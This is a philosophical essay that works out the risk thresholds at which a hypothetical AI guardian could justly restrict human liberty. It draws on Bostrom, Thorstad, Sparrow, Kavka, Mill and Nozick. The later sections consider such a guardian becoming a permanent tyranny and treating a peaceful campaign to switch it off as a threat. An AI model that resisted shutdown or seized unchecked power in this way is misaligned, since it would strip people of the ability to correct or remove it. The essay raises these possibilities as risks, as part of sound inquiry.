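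The same arithmetic applies to Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Suppose the first war would make this century and the next five worthless, after which civilisation would be as good as before. On the total view, the guardian's break-even probability would be about 0.8% for the first war and 0.005% for the second. On the person-affecting view, which here counts only people alive today, the figures would be 5.05% and 5%. A mandate with one probability threshold for all "devastation", which for Bostrom includes the death of 15% of the population, would therefore suit the person-affecting view better than the total view, on which the threshold for extinction should be much lower.

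In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, on the total view, the chance that humanity ever settles the stars matters far more than how soon it does. Every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives, but the galaxies will last for billions of years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years.

If humanity could last a billion years, with centuries no better than this one, the break-even probability in the standard case would be one in 200 million. If there could be 10³² future lives, and about ten billion people live per century now, it would be around one in 2 × 10²³. A guardian with that threshold would restrict everyone's liberty in response to any danger it could detect.

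The guardian might still refuse to restrict liberty because of the danger it poses itself. Suppose again that the future would last 1,000 centuries, and that the restriction has a 1% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The break-even probability then rises from 0.005% to just over 1%, almost all of it due to the risk of tyranny. People who hold the total view therefore have little reason to argue about the 0.05 assigned to the lost century of freedom, and should care mostly about whether the guardian could go wrong irreversibly.

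### Would there be a long future to protect?

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and disputes the length of the future. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries:

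(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries, compared with almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%. A higher risk therefore lowers the expected value of the future, so people who are very worried about extinction have less reason to think that preventing it this century is astronomically important.

In the standard case, the break-even probability for this century is 0.05 × r, where r is the risk in each later century. Thorstad also considers the "time of perils", a phrase associated with Carl Sagan, in which the risk is high for a while and then drops. The table includes two versions of this scenario.

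| Risk after this century | Expected further centuries | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Later centuries don't count | 0 | 5% |
| 20% in every century | 4 | 1% |
| 20% for nine centuries, then 0.1% | About 138 | 0.04% |
| 20% for one century, then 0.1% | 800 | 0.006% |
| 0.1% in every century | 999 | 0.005% |

Thorstad's argument can raise the threshold by a factor of 200, but it weakens the case for restricting liberty much less than that number suggests. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of life, whether that risk is 20% or 0.1%. The restriction is as bad as losing a twentieth of a century of life, so it is worth imposing either way. Thorstad was arguing against people who rank preventing extinction far above work on poverty or global health, but a guardian can have good reason to act even if the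 stakes are not astronomical.

The threshold would also fall if future centuries were better than this one. If the second century were worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much, and so on, the break-even probability at a constant 20% risk would fall from 1% to 0.2%. Thorstad accepts that growth raises the value of survival, but notes that pessimism about risk then reduces that value even more sharply, because the best centuries are the ones humanity is least likely to reach.

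The time of perils makes the most difference, provided it is short. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting it to be short. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how greater wisdom would cut the risk so far and so fast. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that rich societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model the danger comes from consumption, and Thorstad replies that pessimists mostly fear new technology, such as engineered diseases and rogue AI. Societies may also spend too little on safety, since each country would rather leave the expense to others.

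He leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. This is close to a guardian's purpose. If a guardian could keep the risk at 0.1% in every later century, the future would be long enough to justify a very low threshold today. But if that took endless restrictions, the loss from them would no longer be a one-time 0.05.

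*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that nobody knows the long-run risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which implies about 1,000 more years on average. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and a risk of 0.01% a year implies about 10,000 years. Someone who finds these two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as at a constant risk of about 0.018% a year. That rate is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1% because the lower risk contributes most of the expected years. In the standard case, the break-even probability would be 0.5% on Stern's figure, 0.05% on Ng's and about 0.09% for someone who finds them equally credible.

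This reply seems right when we average over possible futures, and it means that pessimists must be very confident to keep the threshold high. On the total view, even a 1% chance that humanity will survive for a billion years would bring the threshold below one in a million. The reply also makes the guardian's behaviour depend on the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

### When only people alive now count

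Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter. Most of them will die within a few decades anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

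(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97%. The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 33%, or 67% with the doubled quality. The basic cutoff is far above most of those Jones found, mainly because he discounted the future and usually assumed smaller gains in lifespan.

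If a guardian with these values had to choose between banning superintelligence forever and allowing it now, it would choose the ban only if the risk were above 97%. On the total view, the threshold could be thousands of times lower if a long future were at stake and the ban lasted only a century. Part of that difference comes from the length of the ban, because a permanent ban would also deprive later generations of the benefits superintelligence could bring.

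Discounting weakens Bostrom's case because most of the extra years are far away. With a yearly chance of dying m and a discount rate ρ, a life is worth 1 / (m + ρ) discounted years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years count as 18.2 and the 1,400 years as 32.6, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it falls to 61%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff at the 3% rate rises to 72%.

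Discounting also widens the gap between the risks that old and young people would accept. Without it, someone with ten years left and someone with 60 years left would both accept a risk of more than 95%. At a 3% discount rate, the first would accept up to 76% and the second only 34%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner.

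People may also value each extra year less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this using the kind of formula economists use for consumption, with a coefficient of 0.26 taken from health economics. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, and the simple cutoff falls only from 97% to 93%. A person with this coefficient would reject the coin toss but accept a gamble with a 40% chance of immediate death and a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that too, so 0.26 may be too low for gambles of this kind.

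Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view that life beyond about 70 adds little. If the extra years counted for nothing, no risk would be acceptable unless life also became better. Doubling its quality would justify a risk of up to 50%. He rejects this view because old age now usually means illness and loss, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

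The 97% figure applies only if a ban must last forever. In practice, a guardian could delay the launch while researchers made it safer, and Bostrom devotes most of the paper to how long such delays should be. In his basic timing model, without discounting, people should wait until the risk of failure falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. Waiting longer would cost more in ordinary deaths than it saved in safety.

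| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1% |

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years, or 11.3 years with a 3% discount rate. So even a guardian that cared only about people alive today might impose a temporary ban at a risk of a few percent if it expected rapid progress. Bostrom himself advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system.

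He says the models exclude future generations and questions he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. A pause could also have bad side effects, including a control apparatus that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he originally planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but that this future work "might never get done". The note adds that judging the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

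### Objections to Bostrom's gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage that sets future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first. The criticism has some merit, since a policymaker may remember the 97% and forget the assumptions, but it does not show a mistake in the calculation.

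Häggström's other criticisms are directly relevant to a guardian's threshold. Bostrom considers how much people care about their living relatives and friends, and finds that the effects roughly cancel out, because the young care about the old and the old care about the young. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom mentions such preferences in a footnote, but he gives them no weight in his models.

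Giving even a small weight to future people would greatly lower Bostrom's simple cutoff. Suppose that unless the launch kills everyone, humanity will last another 100,000 years at its present size, with or without superintelligence. That amounts to 100,000 years of future life for each person now alive. If each of those years counts for 1% as much as a year for an existing person, the cutoff falls from 97% to 57%. At 10% it is 12%, and at full weight it is 1.3%. Someone could therefore care mainly about people alive today and still want the guardian to forbid a launch that Bostrom's model would allow.

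Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept such a gamble for themselves. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He admits that a defender of the gamble could reply that people are confused about what they really want, but he thinks acting on that reply would be unacceptably paternalistic. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

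A commenter on the forum version raised another objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His simple model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the plan horrific. They argued that the gamble must be at least as horrific, because anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the plan, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

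Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The model ignores how benefits are distributed and whether extra years lose value. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are identical. Such killing would also lead to very unequal outcomes, even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance beforehand.

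The second half of this reply weakens the comparison, since many people think that killing is worse than exposing others to a risk, and some care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. But none of Bostrom's formulas include these considerations. The commenter answered that the more elaborate models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero, but those decades are most of the life that the people alive at the start have left.

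## How bad would the loss of freedom be?

In the standard case, the loss from a century of restriction is 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe. People may disagree about that figure because they mean different things by freedom or expect the restriction to last for different lengths of time.

### Three kinds of freedom

On the simplest view, people are free when nobody stops them from doing what they want. Philosophers call this negative liberty. A guardian that closed private biology laboratories would interfere with almost nobody except the people who work in them. Watching people doesn't by itself stop them from doing anything, so on this view even worldwide surveillance takes away little freedom until somebody acts on it. A guardian might even reduce interference overall. Bostrom notes that better methods of social control could reduce crime and the need for harsh punishments,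 and that strong global governance could prevent wars.

Freedom can also mean having worthwhile things to choose from. On this view, closing the laboratories harms patients as well as biologists, because patients lose treatments that would have been invented there. But a ban on growing smallpox at home removes an option that hardly anyone values. Surveillance is worse on this view than on the view that counts only interference, because some ways of living are possible only in private. Bostrom warns that people with unusual lifestyles or unpopular beliefs could lose the protection of anonymity, and that everyone might become more "guarded and blandly conventional" if they thought their every word was on record. Someone who counts only interference might value a century of closed laboratories and constant surveillance at 0.99, which gives a break-even probability of 1%. Someone who also counts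 the lost medicines and privacy might value it at 0.9, which gives 10%.

A third tradition, called republicanism (unrelated to the American party), holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still a slave. On this view, people could lose their freedom to a guardian that never restricts anyone.

### Living under a guardian that never intervenes

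In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies the republican view to superintelligent AI. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, by which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if whoever interferes doesn't have to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. A democracy's laws can restrict citizens without dominating them, because citizens can contest the laws and, as a last resort, overthrow the government.

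Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much work on AI safety aims to ensure that a superintelligence would care about human interests. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because people would still be pets even if the superintelligence treated them kindly. People who depended on a machine's goodwill would have a strong incentive to please it, and worrying about how it might respond would make it harder for them to plan.

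Sparrow considers two ways around the problem. The first is to have the AI only carry out what people had deliberated on and decided. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power, so people would have no remedy if it stopped carrying out their decisions. The second is for its designers to guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that such a guarantee strains republican intuitions, but he thinks people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them whenever it wanted to. For them to be free, it would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that designers could impose such a limit, and he adds that permanently fixing an AI's motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from our own.

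That last worry is weaker for a guardian with a narrow mandate, which needs a fixed idea of catastrophe but not of the good life. A stronger reply is that people without a guardian may not have the freedom Sparrow wants to protect. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders could have killed millions of Indians, who had no vote in either country. By Pettit's definition, the superpowers dominated India even though they never attacked it. If anyone could make a deadly virus at home, everyone would live at the mercy of their neighbours. A guardian that prevented such attacks would replace many dominating powers with one.

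This could still be a bad exchange, because rival powers can check each other but perhaps nothing could check the guardian. How bad it is depends on how far people can contest what the guardian does. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent parties and to reveal only the information a decision requires. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes "provably beneficial surveillance" as part of a search for protection that would keep most of the benefits of liberal institutions. A public restriction threshold would also make the guardian's power less arbitrary, because people could object if it restricted liberty over a risk below the threshold. But anyone who can overrule a guardian can also stop it from preventing an attack.

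If Sparrow is right, people lose this kind of freedom as soon as the guardian starts work. Suppose the loss is worth 0.2 a century. Life under an idle guardian is then worth 0.8, and life under one that restricts people is worth 0.75. Once the guardian exists, the break-even probability for a restriction that removes all the risk is 6.25%, not far from the original 5%. But before building a guardian that would have to impose the restriction, people must compare 0.75 with the value of life without any guardian, so they should build it only if the risk is above 25%. Someone who objected only to domination would build the guardian only if the risk was above 20%, but once it existed they would let it restrict people at any risk above zero, because the restriction would not make people any more dominated.

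Sparrow's argument therefore bears mainly on whether to build a guardian. He concludes that anyone who expects AI research to produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing that research at all. He also concedes that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, though he doesn't say how dangerous the world would have to be to justify this.

### The Cold War argument over surrender

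People in the West argued about a similar choice in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when some thought that avoiding nuclear war might mean accepting communist rule. In *Has Man a Future?*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1961) answered those who said they would prefer human extinction to a communist victory. He argued that nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses", whereas later generations could improve communism even if it was as bad as its worst enemies believed. History contained many dreadful tyrannies, he noted, and in time people had reformed or ended them.

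Opponents of communism liked to quote the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who had asked for liberty or death. Russell pointed out that Henry's death might have helped other Americans become free, but a nuclear war could not bring ordered liberty to anyone. He added that the war would kill huge numbers of people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel. *The Quick and the Dead*, a critical editorial of the period, described Russell and his allies as putting "life" above everything else, even if that meant surrender.

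The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) thought the choice was false because the balance of terror could continue until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He considered it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life, and he warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". For Hook, the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life, to say "no" to tyranny and to be different.

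Hook's most important objection was to Russell's optimism about how tyrannies end. Those who resisted Hitler could look to countries that were still free or hostile to him. A communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its entire resistance movement or be destroyed immediately. People who had disarmed because they were persuaded that no cause is worth annihilation would then give up the resisters for the same reason. If Hook was right, Russell could not infer from the fall of earlier tyrannies that a worldwide one would fall too. The same doubt applies to a guardian with a monopoly of force.

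The German philosopher Karl Jaspers went further than Hook. *Nuclear existentialism* (Bousquet, 2024) explains that Jaspers considered totalitarian rule and nuclear war equally grave dangers, and refused to accept the first to avoid the second. Jaspers believed that without freedom people would merely survive as biological organisms, and that they could rightly risk their lives, even all human life, for a life worth living. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics who admired Jaspers's book, objected that people who sacrifice themselves for a cause hope others will carry it on or at least remember their deaths, and a nuclear war might leave nobody to do either.

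On the standard case's scale, Jaspers valued life under totalitarian rule at about 0, the same as catastrophe, so no risk of catastrophe below 100% could justify imposing it. Someone who agrees with him could still accept a licensing scheme for DNA synthesis, which might leave life worth 0.999. Jaspers and Russell were arguing about total rule, and a mandate that called both total rule and a licensing scheme "restriction" would confuse two very different losses.

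### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka looked for a way to make the nuclear choice without assigning numbers to it. As he saw it, a superpower that kept its nuclear weapons would run a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, while one that gave them up would run a greater risk of the lesser disaster, domination by its rival. He thought neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly guide this choice, because expected utility requires probabilities and values that nobody could estimate reliably, and maximin ignores probabilities.

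Kavka proposed choosing the option least likely to end in disaster, whether war or domination. He concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible even for a utilitarian, because deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination.

The rule makes sense only if people lack reliable figures for the probabilities and harms but still know which disaster is more likely and which is worse. The disasters must also be roughly comparable in size. Otherwise, following the rule could mean accepting a 1% risk of extinction to avoid a 2% risk of recession. And one disaster must be clearly more likely than the other, because if the probabilities are close, people could easily rank them wrongly.

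Suppose deterrence carries a 5% risk of war and disarmament a 10% risk of domination. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, whereas expected utility favours it only if domination is more than half as bad as war. Jaspers would have accepted that it is, but Russell could have replied that domination would eventually end, while a war might destroy everything humanity could ever achieve. If so, the harms are not comparable and the rule does not apply. People therefore have to judge roughly how bad tyranny is before they can use the rule, although it was meant to make measuring that unnecessary.

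A guardian presents the same choice. If it would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5% but bring a 2% risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk of disaster would fall to about 2.5%, and Kavka's rule would favour the guardian. If the original risk were only 1%, the rule would oppose the guardian. The rule doesn't count the 0.05 that people would lose under an ordinary restriction, because that loss isn't a disaster.

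In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka argues that the acceptable risk of making a nuclear threat depends partly on how grave a wrong it prevents, so people might not need to be nearly certain that the threat will work. He was replying to the philosopher Lackey, who had argued that they do need near certainty, because carrying out the threat would be so terrible. By Kavka's reasoning, people might accept a 2% risk of tyranny to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a regional disaster.

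### Temporary and permanent restrictions

Counting 1,000 further centuries lowers the threshold for a one-century restriction to 0.005%, but the loss from a permanent restriction grows with the length of the future. If a permanent restriction takes away 5% of the value of every century, N restricted centuries are worth 0.95 × N. Leaving people free is worth N × (1 − p) on average. N cancels out, so the threshold for p is 5% however long the future is.

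Between these extremes, the threshold rises in proportion to the length of the restriction. With 1,001 centuries at stake, the break-even probabilities are:

| Length of the restriction | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.005% |
| 10 centuries | 0.05% |
| 100 centuries | 0.5% |
| All 1,001 centuries | 5% |

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, if humanity would otherwise last another million years at about its present size, with 100 trillion future lives. A permanent restriction that made each of those lives 5% worse would be as bad as losing five trillion lives. Anyone who considers future people when assessing extinction should also do so when assessing permanent restrictions.

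The 5% figure is based on all the danger coming in the first century. If the danger returns every century, a permanent restriction prevents much more of it. Over 1,001 centuries, a restriction that removed the whole danger would break even at a risk of only about 0.01% per century, or about 10% over the whole period. This total is higher than 5% because a catastrophe that could come at any time would, on average, destroy only about half of the future.

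Supporters of a temporary guardian therefore need good reason to expect that it will end. Goertzel's AI Nanny would hand over control within 200 years. If the restriction lasted all 200 years, the threshold would be about 0.01% with 1,001 centuries at stake. A 10% chance that the restriction would never end would raise the threshold to about 0.5%, roughly 50 times as high, because most of the expected loss of freedom would come from the possibility of a failed handover.

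A restriction may also last because the danger lasts. Bostrom observes that people cannot un-invent things. Once someone discovers how to build a dangerous weapon, the world stays vulnerable until people develop an affordable defence or lose the ability to build the weapon. If neither ever happens, a guardian could never safely lift its restrictions, even if everyone had agreed that its powers should be temporary.

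*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom's proposals, argues that most dangerous inventions probably have technological antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might prevent bioterrorism as effectively as strict surveillance of laboratories. This is a guess about future inventions, and some weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against. But if the guess is right for biology, a guardian that closed every laboratory could delay the vaccines and prolong the danger that justified the closure. A restriction that allowed defensive research might end sooner, so the guardian could set a lower risk threshold for imposing it.

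### How a guardian could become a tyrant

The calculations so far assume that the guardian keeps to its mandate. In the one-century standard case, suppose there is a 2% chance that its powers are used for oppression, and that this would be as bad as extinction, which is worth 0. A restricted century is then worth 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 on average, so the threshold rises from 5% to 6.9%. If oppression is instead worth −1, the average falls by another 0.02 and the threshold rises to 8.9%.

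When later centuries count, the length of the oppression matters much more. In this table, an ordinary restriction still lasts for one century and removes all the risk, and the chance of oppression is 2%:

| If the guardian's powers become oppressive | One century counts | 1,001 centuries count |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression worth 0, ends after 10 centuries | 6.9% | 0.025% |
| Oppression worth 0, never ends | 6.9% | 2.0% |
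| Oppression worth −1 per century, never ends | 8.9% | 4.0% |

Russell expected tyrannies to end, while Hook feared that a worldwide one might not. With 1,001 centuries at stake, this disagreement changes the threshold by a factor of about 80, even if they agree on how bad each century of tyranny would be.

Toby Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that an endless dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. In his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He quoted this estimate on Econlib in 2008 and admitted that it involved guesswork. He also worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used to justify a world government, and he thought that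 those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

Caplan summarised his reasons in an earlier post on Econlib (2005). He thought the main obstacle to a lasting totalitarian regime was succession, since the next leaders may not believe in the system. A regime with free neighbours cannot easily shield its future leaders from outside influences, because isolation would leave it dangerously far behind its rivals. He concluded that the main technological danger was anything that helped to solve the succession problem, and the main political danger was movement towards world government. A worldwide AI guardian that did not age and could preserve its goals would need no successor and have no rivals, so neither obstacle would stop it if those goals were oppressive.

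80,000 Hours accepts that totalitarians might capture institutions created to manage global risks, but doesn't consider this particularly likely. A regime that tried to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. These obstacles are reassuring about an international agency with a few thousand inspectors, but much less so about a guardian, because its designers would have to solve many of the technical problems and make resistance ineffective just for it to do its job.

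Bostrom himself lists many ways such powers could go wrong. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. A world government would create a single point of failure. If an ideology or interest group captured it, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. A world government might also seem less legitimate than national governments, become rigid or drift away from the public interest. Several of these failures could happen even if the guardian followed its rules. For example, if the rules protect a bad political system from every serious challenge, a guardian that follows them perfectly would keep that system in place.

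*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further, arguing that Bostrom's global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. The state could protect humanity from dangerous technology only by staying in power, so it would have a reason to find and destroy dissent. The essay's rough estimate is that at least 15% of people would strongly resent such a state, and it warns that executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. It also notes that states have caused many of the deadliest events in history, often within their own borders. The Khmer Rouge, for example, executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population.

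These examples involve human rulers who wanted power or feared losing it. A guardian need not have those motives, and if it could disarm people without injuring them, it would not need to massacre them. But part of its task is to protect its ability to prevent catastrophe, so it might treat a peaceful campaign to switch it off as a threat. Its mandate would need to permit such campaigns explicitly, even if that made the guardian easier to remove when it was most needed.

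If tyranny could also arise without the guardian, the threshold should depend on how much the guardian changes the total risk of tyranny. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse project begun in a crisis. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years is equivalent to about 0.5% per century. Suppose the guardian would prevent every other tyranny but has a 2% chance of becoming one itself, as bad as extinction. Subtracting Caplan's 0.5% from that 2% would lower the threshold in the one-century standard case from 6.9% to 6.4%. If the risk without a guardian were 2%, the two risks would cancel and the threshold would return to 5%. If it were 4%, the threshold would fall to about 3%, so someone who feared human dictators more than the guardian would want it to intervene at a lower threshold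 to protect freedom itself.

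## Do individual rights rule out trading liberty for lower risk?

A guardian that restricts people now to make a future tyranny less likely treats freedom as a quantity, giving up some to keep more. Every break-even probability so far depends on such a trade. Many people reject these trades. They think each person has rights that forbid a guardian from locking up an innocent biologist merely because everyone else would gain more than the biologist would lose.

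### Mill's harm principle

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle is the best-known limit on interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for that adult's own good. A guardian that followed this principle could close a laboratory that was about to release a deadly disease, but it could not ban dangerous sports, however many lives the ban would save.

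Most laboratories only pose a risk of releasing one, and Mill is vague about such cases. He thought that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it causes definite damage, or "a definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public. For example, he thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. For the sake of freedom, he wanted society to put up with "merely contingent" injury, where someone breaks no specific duty and perceptibly hurts no particular person.

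Someone who grows bacteria at home as a hobby breaks no specific duty and hurts nobody we can name, so Mill might have left them alone. But if one such hobbyist in a million will start a plague, the risk is definite enough to calculate. Mill doesn't say how probable the harm must be before a guardian should treat the hobby as a definite risk.

Mill's harm principle excludes some reasons for restricting people, but even when conduct poses a definite risk to others, we still have to weigh the harms of interfering against the benefits. Mill held that once someone's conduct affects other people's interests, we may discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. He did this himself with poisons, which people buy both for innocent uses and for murder. He preferred to let people buy them and have sellers record each buyer's name and purpose. A guardian could treat DNA synthesisers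 the same way.

### Nozick on risky acts

Robert Nozick, whose minimal state gave the night-watchman proposal its name, held a stricter view of rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated them as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example that the right not to be killed forbids killing one innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others.

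Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. When one person suffers for the benefit of others, no larger social being both makes the sacrifice and enjoys the reward. He contrasted his view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would require violating some rights when that minimises violations overall. A guardian that imposed an unjust surveillance system to prevent a worse one would be a utilitarian of rights.

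Side constraints are easiest to apply when we know what an act will do. But driving a car or running a railway exposes other people to some chance of death, and Nozick asked how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation. He pointed out that a limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, does not fit the natural-rights tradition, in which stealing even a penny violates a right. If the limit is one penny and we treat a death as a loss of $10 million, exposing someone to a one-in-a-billion chance of death violates their rights.

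Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line. In a footnote, he suggested that it might be a mistake to start from a continuous scale of probabilities, because any line other than 0 or 1 will then look arbitrary. A better theory might start from other considerations, and might even forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He admitted that nobody had produced a satisfactory one.

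A further problem is that a hundred laboratories might each be safe enough alone but too dangerous together. Nozick discussed the same problem in the case of people who punish wrongdoers privately, each by a slightly unreliable method. He argued that nobody is entitled to choose which of them may continue, because an association has only the rights its members transfer to it. By the same reasoning, if no individual may close a laboratory that is safe enough on its own, neither may a guardian acting on everyone's behalf. The laboratories' owners could agree to hold a lottery for a limited number of licences, but each would do better by staying out and letting the others cut back.

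### Paying the people a guardian restricts

Nozick allowed people to forbid some risky activities if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, so banning them from driving might greatly disadvantage them and protect nobody. Nozick thought that others may impose the ban but must make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones, because the manufacturer is no worse off than people normally are.

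If people had to compensate those whom a restriction harms, they would have to work out whether it was worth the money. Suppose that closing private laboratories would mean paying a million biologists $100,000 a year each in compensation. If all 8 billion people split this equally, each would pay $12.50 a year. People who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death should agree to the closure only if it cut the yearly risk of everyone dying by more than 1.25 in a million. People who could afford only ten cents for the same reduction in risk would want a cut a hundred times as large, so the threshold would depend on how rich people are.

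Nozick's compensation principle is much less useful when a guardian restricts everyone. Nozick measured disadvantage by comparison with other people, so a guardian that watches everyone equally disadvantages nobody in his sense. There is also nobody outside the system to pay compensation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this part of Nozick's book weakens the rights he began with. Elsewhere he wrote that no one may use another person without that person's consent, but here he sometimes allows it with compensation. Compensation can make up for the loss but not for the wrong of using somebody. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that Nozick's case for even a minimal state fails at every step. If Warren is right, designers cannot justify a night-watchman AI just by showing that it resembles Nozick's state.

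In another footnote, Nozick left open the question that matters most for a guardian, which is whether we may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He said that he hoped largely to avoid the issue.

### Rights that give way when enough is at stake

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. If every such prohibition is absolute, a guardian must not detain one innocent person for an hour, even to prevent human extinction. Few people accept that conclusion. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that some deontologists therefore prefer threshold constraints, which forbid certain kinds of acts only up to a point.

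The threshold in a threshold constraint is an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, not a probability. Suppose a guardian may detain an innocent person only if that would save at least 1,000 lives. If 999 people are in danger, the guardian must leave the innocent person free, but it may detain the innocent person once one more person wanders into danger. It is hard to see why one more person in danger should so change what the guardian owes the innocent person.

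The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary. As Hurd (2018) describes his worry in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and the thresholds have nothing to do with the rest of the theory. She thinks that whether he is right depends on how we understand a more basic issue for deontology.

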